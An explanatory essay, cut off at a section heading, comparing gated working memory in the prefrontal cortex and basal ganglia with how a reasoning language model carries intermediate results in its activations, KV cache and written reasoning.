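# Internal activations or written reasoning: what corresponds to prefrontal working memory in a reasoning language model

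## Gated working memory in the brain and the two memories of a reasoning model

Working memory is the small amount of information held ready for a current task, together with the control over that information. A person adding 47 and 38 in their head uses it to hold the carried 1. Working memory depends on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to keep the information active. It also depends on the basal ganglia, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain, which help control what gets in and what gets used.

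A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before it answers. It has to carry partial results from one step of a problem to the next, and it can hold them in two places. These are its activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network, and the text it has written so far. The text could be considered the model's working memory, since the steps are visible there, or it could be considered a notepad, with the working memory inside the network. Choosing between these views takes some knowledge of how both the brain and the model work.

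Newell and Simon coined the term "working memory" in 1956 for computers, according to Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, and psychologists borrowed it in 1960 for the goals and subgoals that people keep in mind while they carry out a plan. In 2017 the psychologist Nelson Cowan counted nine definitions in use.

### How the prefrontal cortex holds on, and how the basal ganglia let go

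Much of the basic evidence comes from experiments on monkeys. A monkey stares at a spot in the middle of a screen while a light flashes to one side. After the light goes out, the monkey must keep staring at the spot through a delay. When the spot disappears, the monkey must move its eyes to where the light had been. Electrodes in the prefrontal cortex pick up some neurons that fire when the light flashes, some that fire when the eyes move, and some that fire throughout the delay, even though the light is no longer on the screen.

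Most models explain this delay firing by mutual excitation: neurons that represent "left" excite one another, so the pattern keeps itself going once something has started it. A type of receptor that responds to the chemical NMDA, and that behaves a little like a switch, helps to stabilise the pattern. Hazy and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers blocked these receptors in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The delay firing stopped and the monkeys got worse at the task, whereas blocking another common receptor type, AMPA, did not have that effect. Activity in the back of the cortex can also outlast a stimulus, but only for a few hundred milliseconds, and the next stimulus overwrites it. (Some researchers think that part of the content can survive a delay without any firing, in temporarily strengthened synapses.)

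A network that holds information this firmly has trouble taking in anything new, but one that takes in new information easily loses what it was holding with every distraction. Modellers resolve this conflict with a gate. Incoming information replaces what the neurons hold while the gate is open, and the neurons keep what they have while it is closed.

In the most developed account, the basal ganglia open this gate by lifting an inhibition. Neurons in their output nuclei fire constantly and so inhibit the thalamus, a relay station that exchanges excitation with the frontal cortex. "Go" neurons in the striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, inhibit those output nuclei, which allows the thalamus and cortex to excite each other. "NoGo" neurons, also in the striatum, act through an extra nucleus and strengthen the inhibition of the thalamus. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the textbook Computational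 Cognitive Neuroscience, suggests counting the inhibitory links in each path. The Go path has two, which cancel out, while the NoGo path has three, which leaves a net inhibition. A Go signal therefore lets through activity that is already waiting but doesn't create any.

The same circuit controls movement, where the evidence for it is strongest. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Control* explains that a plan to move can be active in the premotor cortex without any muscle moving until the striatum lifts the inhibition. In one experiment reviewed in *Multiple gates on working memory* (Chatham and Badre, 2015), mice chose between two ports while researchers used light to switch on either Go or NoGo neurons in the striatum. Switching on Go neurons produced more choices towards the opposite side of the body, and switching on NoGo neurons produced fewer. The light worked only if it arrived together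 with the cue, and it worked best when the two options were almost equally good. The idea behind gated working memory is that copies of this loop further forward in the brain control thoughts the way the motor loop controls movements.

### PBWM and its stripes

O'Reilly and Frank's *Making working memory work* (2006) turned this idea into a computer simulation that learns, called PBWM ("prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory"). The simulated prefrontal cortex consists of stripes, small groups of neurons that connect densely with each other and only weakly with neighbouring groups. Each stripe has its own gate. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly's *Banishing the homunculus* (2006) estimates that the human prefrontal cortex has perhaps 20,000 stripes.

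Separate gates matter because most tasks require a person to change one thing in memory and leave the rest alone. In earlier models, a pulse of dopamine opened the gate for the whole prefrontal cortex at once. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model* notes that this limited those models to a single item.

Within a stripe, the upper layers of cortex show whatever is currently coming in. The deep layers hold the stored content. A Go signal copies the upper layers into the deep ones, and without it the deep layers stay as they were. If we ignore firing rates and treat the gate as simply open or closed, the rule for stripe $i$ is

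$$m_i(t) = g_i(t)\,x_i(t) + \bigl(1 - g_i(t)\bigr)\,m_i(t-1)$$

where $x_i$ is the incoming information, $m_i$ is the stored content, and $g_i$ is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. This is input gating. An open gate writes the new item and erases the old one in the same act.

A driver can remember both the next turn and the shopping list, but only the turn should affect the steering. The textbook version of PBWM therefore pairs each maintenance stripe with an output stripe that has its own gate. Stored content influences attention or action only when this second gate opens, which is called output gating. In the same shorthand, the output is $o_i(t) = r_i(t)\,m_i(t)$, with $r_i$ again 0 or 1. When $r_i$ is 0, the item is still in memory but has no effect on behaviour.

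Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, give an example that uses both gates. A participant is holding a letter, O, and a symbol, %, in memory when an X appears in a red frame. The participant has to judge whether the X matches the last letter in memory, and the red frame means the X should then replace that letter. An output gate must release the O for the judgement and leave the % where it is. An input gate must then put the X into the letter stripe without disturbing the symbol stripe. If the frame were blue, the participant would make the same judgement without updating memory, so the input gate would stay shut.

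An item's role in the task determines which stripe it goes to. For example, *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* applies PBWM to colours paired with orientations, and the orientation determines which stripe stores the colour. The same orientation can later serve as the address for retrieving the colour.

### The 12-AX task, item by item

The standard demonstration of PBWM is the 12-AX task. Symbols appear one at a time, and for each one the participant presses the right key if it is a target and the left key otherwise. The target depends on whether the participant last saw a 1 or a 2. After a 1, it is an X that follows an A, and after a 2, it is a Y that follows a B. Other symbols, such as C or 3, are distractors. The participant may have to remember the 1 or 2 through any number of letter pairs, while the letters keep changing.

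To process the sequence 1, C, A, X, 2, A, X, B, Y, a network that has learned the task needs one stripe for the digit and another for the letter.

| Symbol | What the gates do | Digit stripe | Letter stripe | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go for the digit stripe: store the 1 | 1 | empty | left |
| C | No stripe gets a Go signal | 1 | empty | left |
| A | Go for the letter stripe: store the A, keep the 1 | 1 | A | left |
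| X | Nothing new to store; the 1 and the A guide the response | 1 | A | right |
| 2 | Go for the digit stripe: the 2 replaces the 1 | 2 | A | left |
| A | Go for the letter stripe: store an A again | 2 | A | left |
| X | Nothing new to store; the 2 and the A guide the response | 2 | A | left |
| B | Go for the letter stripe: the B replaces the A | 2 | B | left |
| Y | Nothing new to store; the 2 and the B guide the response | 2 | B | right |

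The C causes some activity in the simulated prefrontal cortex because the upper layers respond to everything, but this activity fades because no gate opens for it. In both X rows, the participant sees an X right after an A, yet the correct key is different, so the choice has to depend on the stored digit. In the walk-through from *Banishing the homunculus*, the stored items and the visible X together are enough to trigger the right key, through the same release of inhibition that governs any other movement. With output stripes added, the stored digit and letter would also have to pass their output gates before they could affect the choice.

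When the 2 arrives, the old A stays in memory, although it is no longer useful. In many models, stale content remains until something overwrites it. Chatham and Badre treat clearing outdated items as a control problem separate from input and output, and note that models differ on whether the brain actively removes these items or lets them fade.

PBWM also predicts that different parts of the prefrontal cortex hold the digit and the letters, since they need updating at different times. *Banishing the homunculus* reviews scanning studies in which slowly changing information, like the digit, activated the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, while quickly changing information, like the letters, activated areas further back.

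### How dopamine trains the gate

The theory as described so far does not explain how the brain determines that the 1 is worth storing and the C is not. Without that explanation, it would need a homunculus, a little person in the head, to operate the gates.

In PBWM the gates learn by trial and error, opening more or less at random at first. When the network gets a response right, a burst of simulated dopamine strengthens the Go connections that were active and weakens the NoGo ones. When a response is wrong, dopamine dips below its normal level and the changes are reversed. The two kinds of neuron react in opposite ways because they carry different dopamine receptors, D1 on Go neurons and D2 on NoGo neurons.

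Learning to store the 1 is difficult because the reward comes several symbols later, after an A and an X have appeared and the network has pressed the right key. The 2006 version handled this by letting the dopamine response move earlier, so that if an item in memory reliably led to reward, its arrival came to trigger dopamine by itself. More recent versions use a simpler method. Whenever a gate opens, the synapses involved keep a chemical tag, and the dopamine that follows the eventual outcome changes all the tagged synapses together. In real synapses such tags can last up to 90 minutes, according to LibreTexts, which describes the older scheme as more complex and more prone to error.

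Learning also requires assigning credit to the right stripe. Having many stripes helps because the model can try different gating strategies in parallel, and only one has to be useful. As a side effect, a stripe that opens at the right moments by chance is also rewarded, which the modellers call superstitious gating.

Some evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine, fits the dopamine part of the account. As the model had predicted, patients who had stopped taking their medication learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, while patients on medication learned more from good outcomes. Chatham and Badre report that people with Parkinson's are worse at updating working memory and, surprisingly, better at resisting distraction. Both effects would be expected if the gate were hard to open.

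### How good is the evidence for gates in people?

The clearest test of output gating comes from *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory* (Chatham, Frank and Badre, 2014). On each trial, 22 people saw a letter, a pictorial symbol and a number in an unpredictable order. The number indicated whether the letter, the symbol or both would matter for the response. People could store only what they needed if the number came first, but if it came last, they had already stored both items and had to select one from memory unless both mattered. Trials on which both mattered served as a control, because they put the same load on memory without requiring a choice.

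People were slower when the number came last, and slowest when they then had to select one of two stored items. In the scanner, a region just in front of the premotor cortex responded more strongly under those conditions, and its activity became more closely coupled with that of the striatum. Activity in the cortical region correlated with people's average response speed, while activity in the striatum correlated with how far their slow responses stretched beyond their fast ones, roughly as expected if a gate sometimes opens late. These findings are correlational, but they are more specific than a general effect of task difficulty.

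Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank tested 30 people on the task with coloured frames and found that responses were slower whenever the demand on the input gate, the output gate or the response changed from one trial to the next. Brain waves recorded from the scalp showed a separate signature for each, and the three signatures overlapped in time.

Some evidence does not fit this account. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, which used a very strong scanner, found no increase in striatal activity when the gate to working memory should have been opening, and some evidence against any role for the basal ganglia at that moment. The paper adds that its comparison does not fully capture the gate in the models. Hazy and colleagues, two of whom built PBWM, have also raised the possibility that the basal ganglia mainly control output, and that another route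 through the thalamus controls what the prefrontal cortex stores. The claim that people selectively update and selectively use what they hold in mind is therefore better supported than the claim about which nucleus does which. The first claim matters most for a comparison with a reasoning model, because the model has no nuclei.

### What a transformer carries from one token to the next

Neural networks had gates of this sort before PBWM. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, has memory units that hold a value indefinitely, with one learned gate controlling what enters them and another controlling what leaves. The LSTM was a standard choice for language tasks for years, until the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, displaced it. The transformer has no such memory unit.

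A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence. The network starts by looking up a vector for the token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then takes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at a given position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

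$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector as it enters layer $l$. By the top of the stack, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. To remove something from the residual stream, a layer has to add its negative, whereas an open gate in a PBWM stripe multiplies the old content by zero.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is what moves information between positions. At each position a layer computes three further vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

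$$w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The layer then takes the average of the values with those weights, $\sum_{s \le t} w_{ts} v_s$, and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream at $t$. A key works something like a label on a box, and the value is what is in the box. Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different learned queries, keys and values.

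Attention only looks backwards, so a new token changes nothing at the positions before it. The software can therefore compute the keys and values for each position once and store them. These are the cached keys and values, often called the KV cache, and the cache grows by one set of entries per layer with every token. (Some models compress the cache or drop old entries from parts of it to save memory.)

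A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the network converts the top vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling. The software adds the new token to the end of the text, the network looks up the token's starting vector, and the next forward pass begins at the bottom layer. Only the chosen token goes back in, not the top vector from the previous pass, so a chain of computing steps longer than the stack of layers has to pass through the text.

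When such a model processes an X in the 12-AX sequence, attention can reach back to the 1 and the A because their keys and values are still in the cache. The monkey had to remember a light that had gone out, and the participant a digit that had left the screen, but the prompt remains available to the model. Remembering the input is therefore a much smaller problem for a transformer than for a brain, and the revealing cases are those where the model must hold information that was never in the input.

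A model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and sells 7. The number 36 does not appear in the question. A model that reasons in writing might produce "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29". Just before it writes the first 36, something in the residual stream has to make "36" the likely next token. Sampling then turns that into a token in the text. The token gets a fresh starting vector, the layers compute keys and values at its position, and attention can retrieve the 36 from there when the model subtracts 7. If the model instead answers "29" straight away, any 36 it worked out on the way existed only in the activations.

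Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model largely by having it write many attempts at problems with checkable answers, then adjusting its weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so the training does little directly to make the written reasoning show the computation that produced the answer.

### The two candidates

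The candidates for the counterpart of what the prefrontal cortex holds are these:

- The activations: the residual stream at each position and layer, and the cached keys and values that the network computes from it.
- The written reasoning: the sequence of tokens that the model has generated before its answer and that it can reread while it generates more.

The prompt is closer to a stimulus that stays in view than to either kind of memory, even though the network also caches keys and values for it.

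"Activations" covers both the residual stream and the cached keys and values, which last for different lengths of time. The network builds the residual stream for the current token from scratch, starting from that token's vector, and it isn't used again after the forward pass. In the pen example, the state that made "36" a likely next token lasts for one pass. The cached keys and values usually last until the end of the response, and every later token can use them. The residual stream could therefore hold information over a delay of a single forward pass, but only the cache could hold it over hundreds of tokens.

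The prompt and the generated tokens also completely determine the cache, given the same weights. An engineer could delete the cache in the middle of a response, run the text through the network again, and get the same keys and values back, apart from rounding errors. The text, in turn, affects later tokens only after the layers have turned it into activations. When the model subtracts 7 from 36, the 36 is in both the text and the cache, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them should be called working memory.

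## Deciding what a counterpart has to do

The 36 in the pen problem is in both the text and the cache, so to choose between them we need some idea of what working memory has to do. It's safer to settle this before looking at results from models, because both candidates are superficially appealing. The criteria below come from the neuroscience of the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia.

| No. | Criterion | In the brain | In a reasoning model |
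|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persistence | Content outlasts the stimulus by seconds | An intermediate result that was never in the prompt stays available over many tokens |
| 2 | Selective writing and reading | Gates let some items in, and let some stored items affect behaviour | The task determines which content gets in and which content gets used |
| 3 | Small capacity, with interference | People hold about four items, and extra items cost accuracy | Performance falls as items are added, and items get confused with each other |
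| 4 | Transformation in steps | People can rotate, reorder or add to what they are holding | Content changes from one step to the next without new input |
| 5 | Causal control | Disturbing the activity changes behaviour | Changing the content changes the answer to match |
| 6 | A gate that learns from reward | Dopamine strengthens the gating that led to success | Training on outcomes changes what the model stores and uses |

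The delay experiments on monkeys are the main support for criterion 1, and the research on gating behind PBWM supports criteria 2 and 6.

For causal control, the evidence is as old as the recordings. In 1970 Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander reported that cooling part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys worse at a task with a delay, and that the effect was reversible. Wang, in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity*, also describes a more precise test in mice, which had to lick left or right after a delay, depending on an earlier tone or touch. Researchers used light to silence a premotor region at the start of the delay. The activity there then recovered to one of two patterns, and when it settled into the wrong one, the mouse licked on the wrong side. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the error matched the altered content. (The region holds a plan for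 a movement, as Wang points out, and not a memory of the tone.)

People can also hold something in mind and fail to use it. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) mentions participants who neglected a rule throughout a task but could recall it accurately at the end. An item may therefore be in memory without affecting behaviour, so a causal test has to alter the item at a moment when the task requires it.

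The small capacity is harder to interpret because researchers disagree about its source. Some think that memory has a fixed number of slots, and others that all items share a resource, so that each additional item makes the rest less precise. The simulations in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* suggest that learning contributes to the limit. PBWM networks that could not merge similar colours into one stripe did worse than networks that could, even when they had more stripes than items to store. Additional stripes make it harder for reward to reinforce the right gate. A transformer's cache can store many thousands of tokens, so it clearly differs from human working memory if the human limit is one of storage. But if the limit comes from learning or retrieval, a model could have a similar one despite its large cache.

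### Firing, silent synapses and bursts

Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain holds an item. In the traditional account, neural firing sustains itself. Wang compares this to a ball in a valley on a hilly golf course. A gentle tap leaves the ball in the same valley, but a hard hit can send it to another, which represents a different memory. Mathematicians call such a stable state an attractor. The account doesn't require every neuron to fire steadily, and only about 5–10% of recorded neurons do.

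In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that a memory could survive without this firing. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its outgoing synapses and makes them temporarily more effective. If $U$ is a synapse's normal tendency to release transmitter and $u_0$ is the raised value just after a burst of firing, then during silence

$$u(t) = U + (u_0 - U)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

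where $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect fades. With a $\tau$ of 1.5 seconds, about 37% of the increase remains after 1.5 seconds and 5% after 4.5 seconds, so a longer delay needs some firing to refresh the synapses. In the meantime the memory consists of a changed readiness to respond. Input to the whole network would reawaken mainly the neurons whose connections were still strengthened.

Stokes generalised this idea under the name "activity-silent" working memory. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Watanabe and Funahashi, in which monkeys had to remember one location while attending to another for part of the delay. Firing specific to the remembered location almost disappeared during the attention task, even on trials the monkeys got right, and returned afterwards.

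Silent storage is hard to observe because most instruments measure activity. Stokes suggests sending in a standard pulse, like a sonar "ping", and seeing how the response differs. Wolff and colleagues tried this on people in 2017, using an irrelevant flash as the ping. An orientation that people remembered but weren't currently attending to became detectable in scalp recordings only after the flash.

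A reanalysis of the recordings by Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, weakened this evidence for silent storage. They found the unattended orientation in the strength of alpha waves (around 10 cycles per second) before the flash. In the sessions with the clearest recordings, even the original voltage signal contained it. The flash also made the signal less variable from trial to trial, whereas their simulation of silent storage predicted more variability. The flash may therefore have made an existing signal easier to detect. They did find increased variability after magnetic pulses to the brain, so those experiments may still have reached a silent trace.

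The reanalysis has not settled the matter, partly because alpha waves may not store information. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (April 2026) links them to prioritizing an item.

A third account combines firing with synaptic storage. In *Working Memory 2.0*, Miller, Lundqvist and Bastos (2018) argue that firing looks continuous largely because researchers average over many trials. If a neuron fires in short bursts at different moments on each trial, its average firing looks steady. In their account, the synapses hold the content between bursts, and different items take turns to fire. This may also explain why working memory holds few items. If a synaptic trace lasts for $T$ and refreshing one item takes $d$, at most roughly $T/d$ items can survive.

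*Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* (Lundqvist, Herman and colleagues, 2018) tested how this kind of memory might be read. Monkeys saw two objects in a row and later judged whether two test objects matched them in identity and order. Just before each test object appeared, the neurons carried more information about the remembered object it would be compared with, but not about the other one. At these moments, bursts of fast gamma waves became more frequent and bursts of slower beta waves less frequent, and departures from this pattern predicted mistakes. This is good evidence for selective reading (criterion 2), even if beta waves turn out not to be the gate.

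Newer probes can record hundreds of neurons at once, so averaging over trials is unnecessary. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024) reports such recordings from three monkeys remembering a location. Information about the location alternated between "On" periods averaging 192 milliseconds and "Off" periods averaging 146. The location explained 8.2% of the variance in firing during On periods and 0.7% during Off periods, when firing also returned to its spontaneous level. But even during Off periods, which pairs of neurons tended to fire within a few milliseconds of each other depended on the remembered location. This would be expected if synapses stored the location, although the researchers inferred the connections from spike timing and did not measure synapses.

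Mozumder, Wang and colleagues replied in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) with recordings from two other monkeys. When they pooled all the neurons at a site, firing stayed elevated during single trials, with no more silent gaps than chance would produce. In one example, it was above its pre-stimulus level in 57 of 60 consecutive time bins. This steady activity was visible only for locations that the site preferred, so a study that tested other locations could miss it. Yet Mozumder and colleagues also found that information about the location came and went. The two groups agree that the content is clearer at some moments than at others, but disagree about whether the firing that carries it ever stops.

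### Why a cache resembles silent storage

The dispute matters for language models because the cached keys and values are not a pattern of ongoing activity. After the model has written "3 × 12 = 36", the cached entries for 36 do nothing by themselves. They influence a later forward pass to the extent that a query there matches their keys, much as a silent trace shows itself only when new input arrives. (The softmax never gives an entry a weight of exactly zero, so "only when cued" is a slight simplification.)

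The similarity becomes closer in a simplified form of attention without the softmax. The result at position $t$ is then

$$\sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s^\top q_t) = \Bigl(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top\Bigr) q_t$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix of temporary connection strengths. Each token adds to it, and the current query passes through it as input passes through a set of synapses. Ordinary attention has to keep the entries separate because of the softmax, but it too stores the past as a change in how the network will respond. A cached entry doesn't fade or need refreshing, unlike a strengthened synapse.

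Suppose a researcher looks for the 36 in the residual stream while the model is writing the word "and", and doesn't find it. This would suggest that the model had lost the number if working memory had to be continuous activity, but if silent storage counts, the 36 could be in the cache, ready for the subtraction. The reanalysis by Barbosa and colleagues is a reason for caution, since a failure to find something may only mean that the method was too weak. However, researchers can inspect and alter a cache directly, which nobody can do with all the synapses of a monkey.

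But silent storage seems poorly suited to transformation. In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues trained simulated networks with adjustable synapses on several memory tasks. Temporary synaptic changes were enough to store a direction over a short delay. When a network had to judge whether a second direction was the first one rotated by 90°, sustained firing emerged during training, and tasks that required more manipulation produced more of it. A transformer divides storage and transformation in a similar way, because its cached entries don't change once computed. The cache can meet criterion 1, but any transformation has to happen in the residual stream, or over several passes with the text in between.

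### Inner speech, notes or actions

The written reasoning can also resemble several things in a person, most obviously inner speech. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided working memory into a central executive and subordinate stores, one of which later became known as the phonological loop. The loop holds the sounds of words, which fade within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. Experimenters can interfere with it by having people say an irrelevant word such as "the" over and over, a method called articulatory suppression. People then remember fewer words, but still several.

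If written reasoning is the model's inner speech, it is only a subordinate part of working memory. Removing it should hurt performance most on problems with many partial results to keep in order, and should leave some ability to reason. The comparison is weaker on persistence, because the text doesn't fade and the model doesn't have to repeat it to retain it.

In that respect the text is more like notes on paper. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that notes can be part of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was at that address, because he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.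 A chain of thought is also always present and easy to consult, but whether the model relies on it in the same way is an empirical question.

Otto's notebook replaces long-term memory, but the argument also applies to someone who writes down carried digits during a long multiplication. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. On their view, the paper helps with the multiplication, but the thinking happens in the head. A model's text could likewise be external to its thinking.

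Each written token can also be viewed as an action that the model then perceives. Once a token is sampled, the network processes it as it would a token in the prompt. If somebody changed the 36 to a 35 before the network processed it, the 35 would enter in the same way. On this view, working memory would be whatever produced the token and whatever the network retains after reading it. A person who hears their own slip of the tongue can correct it because they still have in mind what they meant to say. A model that wrote "35" but then subtracted 7 from 36 to get 29 would be doing something similar, whereas one that subtracted 7 from 35 to get 28 would be relying on what it had written.

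### Reasoning without language

If the text corresponds to both prefrontal activity and inner speech, then people who lose language should also lose much of their working memory and reasoning. Strokes provide a test because they can cause aphasia, a loss of language that is sometimes almost complete. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that two people with global aphasia, who lacked most of the left-hemisphere language network, could still judge whether pictured events were plausible. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that three men with severe aphasia could solve arithmetic problems, including ones with brackets, although they had trouble understanding who did what to whom in a sentence. The arithmetic result is more relevant here because arithmetic requires intermediate steps.

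Other studies found that reasoning does suffer. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews work by Baldo and colleagues, who gave stroke patients visual puzzles that required no speech. Some could be solved by matching a pattern, while others required relating several features to each other. People with aphasia did disproportionately badly on the relational puzzles.

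*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the studies disagree because they tested different kinds of patients. Many of the patients who reasoned well had mainly lost grammar. They could still match words to pictures and may have kept some inner speech. People who could neither produce meaningful language nor understand simple words did much worse. This could explain the arithmetic results, but it fits less well with the two people with global aphasia, unless judging a picture requires too little reasoning to reveal an impairment. Brain damage is also a crude test, because a large stroke may destroy both language areas and neighbouring areas that reasoning needs.

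The evidence is consistent with language helping some reasoning, but it counts against language as the general medium of working memory. The monkeys show this more simply, since they have prefrontal delay activity but no language. The prefrontal cortex can therefore hold content that was never in words, so resembling inner speech isn't enough to make a text its counterpart. A text could still qualify by doing the same job. A standard transformer needs the text to carry on a long calculation, whereas a person with aphasia can use the brain's many feedback loops.

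### The same job or the same mechanism

Two systems can do the same job in different ways. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained simulated networks to remember an object, some with temporary synaptic changes and some without. Both kinds kept the memory despite distractors, so they match in function. The activity of the networks with synaptic changes looked more like recordings from a monkey's brain, which makes them the closer match to the brain in mechanism.

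Most of the criteria concern function. Anything that lacked persistence, selective use, transformation or causal control would be a poor working memory, whatever it was made of. But the small capacity and the gate trained by reward could be consequences of how brains are built and how they learn. A model without them could still have a working memory, though it would probably fail in different ways from a person.

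In the pen problem, the counterpart can differ depending on whether we compare function or mechanism. The cache matches working memory in function because it holds the 36 between the multiplication and the subtraction. Once the network has computed the cached entries, the software could discard the written "36" and the subtraction would come out the same. For Wang, however, the mechanism of working memory is activity that sustains itself through feedback, and he counts the phonological loop as a long-distance example. The only such loop in a standard transformer runs through the text, so the text is the closer match in mechanism, especially if the model repeats the 36 before using it. If the brain instead stores items in temporarily strengthened synapses, as Mongillo and colleagues proposed, the cache is closer in mechanism as well.

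## Working out what activations and text can each carry

The layers of a transformer run in a fixed order, which limits where a result can go once the network has computed it. For some problems, the activations could carry the intermediate results by themselves within those limits, but for others the model needs the text. We can use the architecture alone to work out a good deal about which problems need the text.

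### The path of one intermediate result

Suppose a model with 60 layers answers the pen problem without writing anything first, and layer 30 computes the 36 while the network is processing the token "12". Layer 30 adds the number to the residual stream at that position, so layers 31 to 60 can use it there. Layer 31 computes its keys and values from this updated residual stream, so when the network reaches the word "sells", layer 31 can attend back to "12" and retrieve the number. Layers 1 to 30 at "sells" can't retrieve it, because their keys and values for "12" were computed before layer 30 added the 36.

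Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write this rule as the set of earlier results that the network can draw on when it computes layer $\ell$ at position $t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

Here $t'$ is an earlier position and $\ell'$ a lower layer. Every move to a later position therefore also goes up at least one layer, so a chain of steps within the activations can't be longer than the number of layers. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to compute at in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit.

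The 36 can only get back to layer 1 as a token. If the model writes it, all 60 layers can work on it in the next forward pass. This would matter if, say, the model subtracts in layers 10 to 20. Those layers can't use a 36 that layer 30 produced, so a model that writes nothing would need a second way to subtract after layer 30. If it writes the 36, it can use the subtraction it already has.

The output of layer 60 is the extreme case. No later layer computes keys and values from it, so it affects later tokens only through the token that the software samples.

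### Is the internal state wiped after each token?

A language model keeps some of its internal state from one token to the next. The residual stream lasts for only one forward pass, but the cached keys and values remain, so, contrary to a common claim, the next pass does not start from the text alone. In the example, layers 31 and above can retrieve the 36 at every later token, although the number appears nowhere in the text. Wang and colleagues call such a result "depth-frozen", meaning that it persists but only layers above the one that produced it can read it.

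Rebuilding the cache from the text would produce the 36 again at the same position and layer, so it makes no difference that the software could do this.

The mistake matters for the choice between the two candidates. If the state were wiped, anything a model retained from one token to the next would have to be in the text, so the text would be the only possible working memory.

### Why the wider channel can be the shallower one

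A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A residual vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, because a network can't use every possible vector as a separate message, and a token that was almost certain to come next conveys very little.

A model can write a number like 36 in one token, but it would need many tokens to describe a rough sense of how promising each of ten approaches looks. Otherwise, it would have to leave that information in the cache, where the lower layers can't read it.

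Depth, the number of further steps that can follow, matters as well as bandwidth, the amount that can pass at once. Suppose clerks in a 60-floor office block can read any file from the floors below, including old ones, but the only thing that can go back down is a one-word slip of paper, sent from the top floor to the ground floor. The files hold far more than the slips, but a job that needs 600 floors of work in sequence can't be finished without nine slips.

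By the same arithmetic, the longest chain of steps in a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens is about $T \times L$ layers. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens that is 60,000, but at most 60 of them can run in a row without passing through a token. Latent reasoning models avoid this bottleneck by feeding whole vectors back. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes one such design to address the same restriction, that shallower layers in standard attention cannot access what deeper layers computed at the preceding token.

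### A ball under one of three cups

Someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps two cups at a time. The prompt gives the starting position and lists $n$ swaps, and the model has to answer where the ball ends up. Suppose our 60-layer model needs six layers to work out the ball's new position from its current position and one swap.

If the model writes nothing, it has to process each swap in layers after those that handled the previous swap. Writing the ball's position after every swap lets it start the next one from the first layer again.

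| Swap | Layers used without writing | Layers used when the model writes each position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| 2 | 7–12 | 1–6 of the next pass |
| 10 | 55–60 | 1–6 of a later pass |
| 11 | 61–66, which don't exist | 1–6 of a later pass |

The model can therefore follow the ball through at most ten swaps without text, but if it writes down the ball's position along the way, it can continue for as long as it has room to write. It doesn't have to write after every swap, because each pass has enough layers for ten. For 25 swaps, it could write the position after the tenth and the twentieth and then answer.

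Each written position only has to distinguish between three cups, which takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. The activations had ample room to store where the ball was after ten swaps, but applying the eleventh swap would have required another six layers.

In this example, the written position does the work that feedback loops do in the prefrontal cortex.

### How a parallel shortcut beats the count

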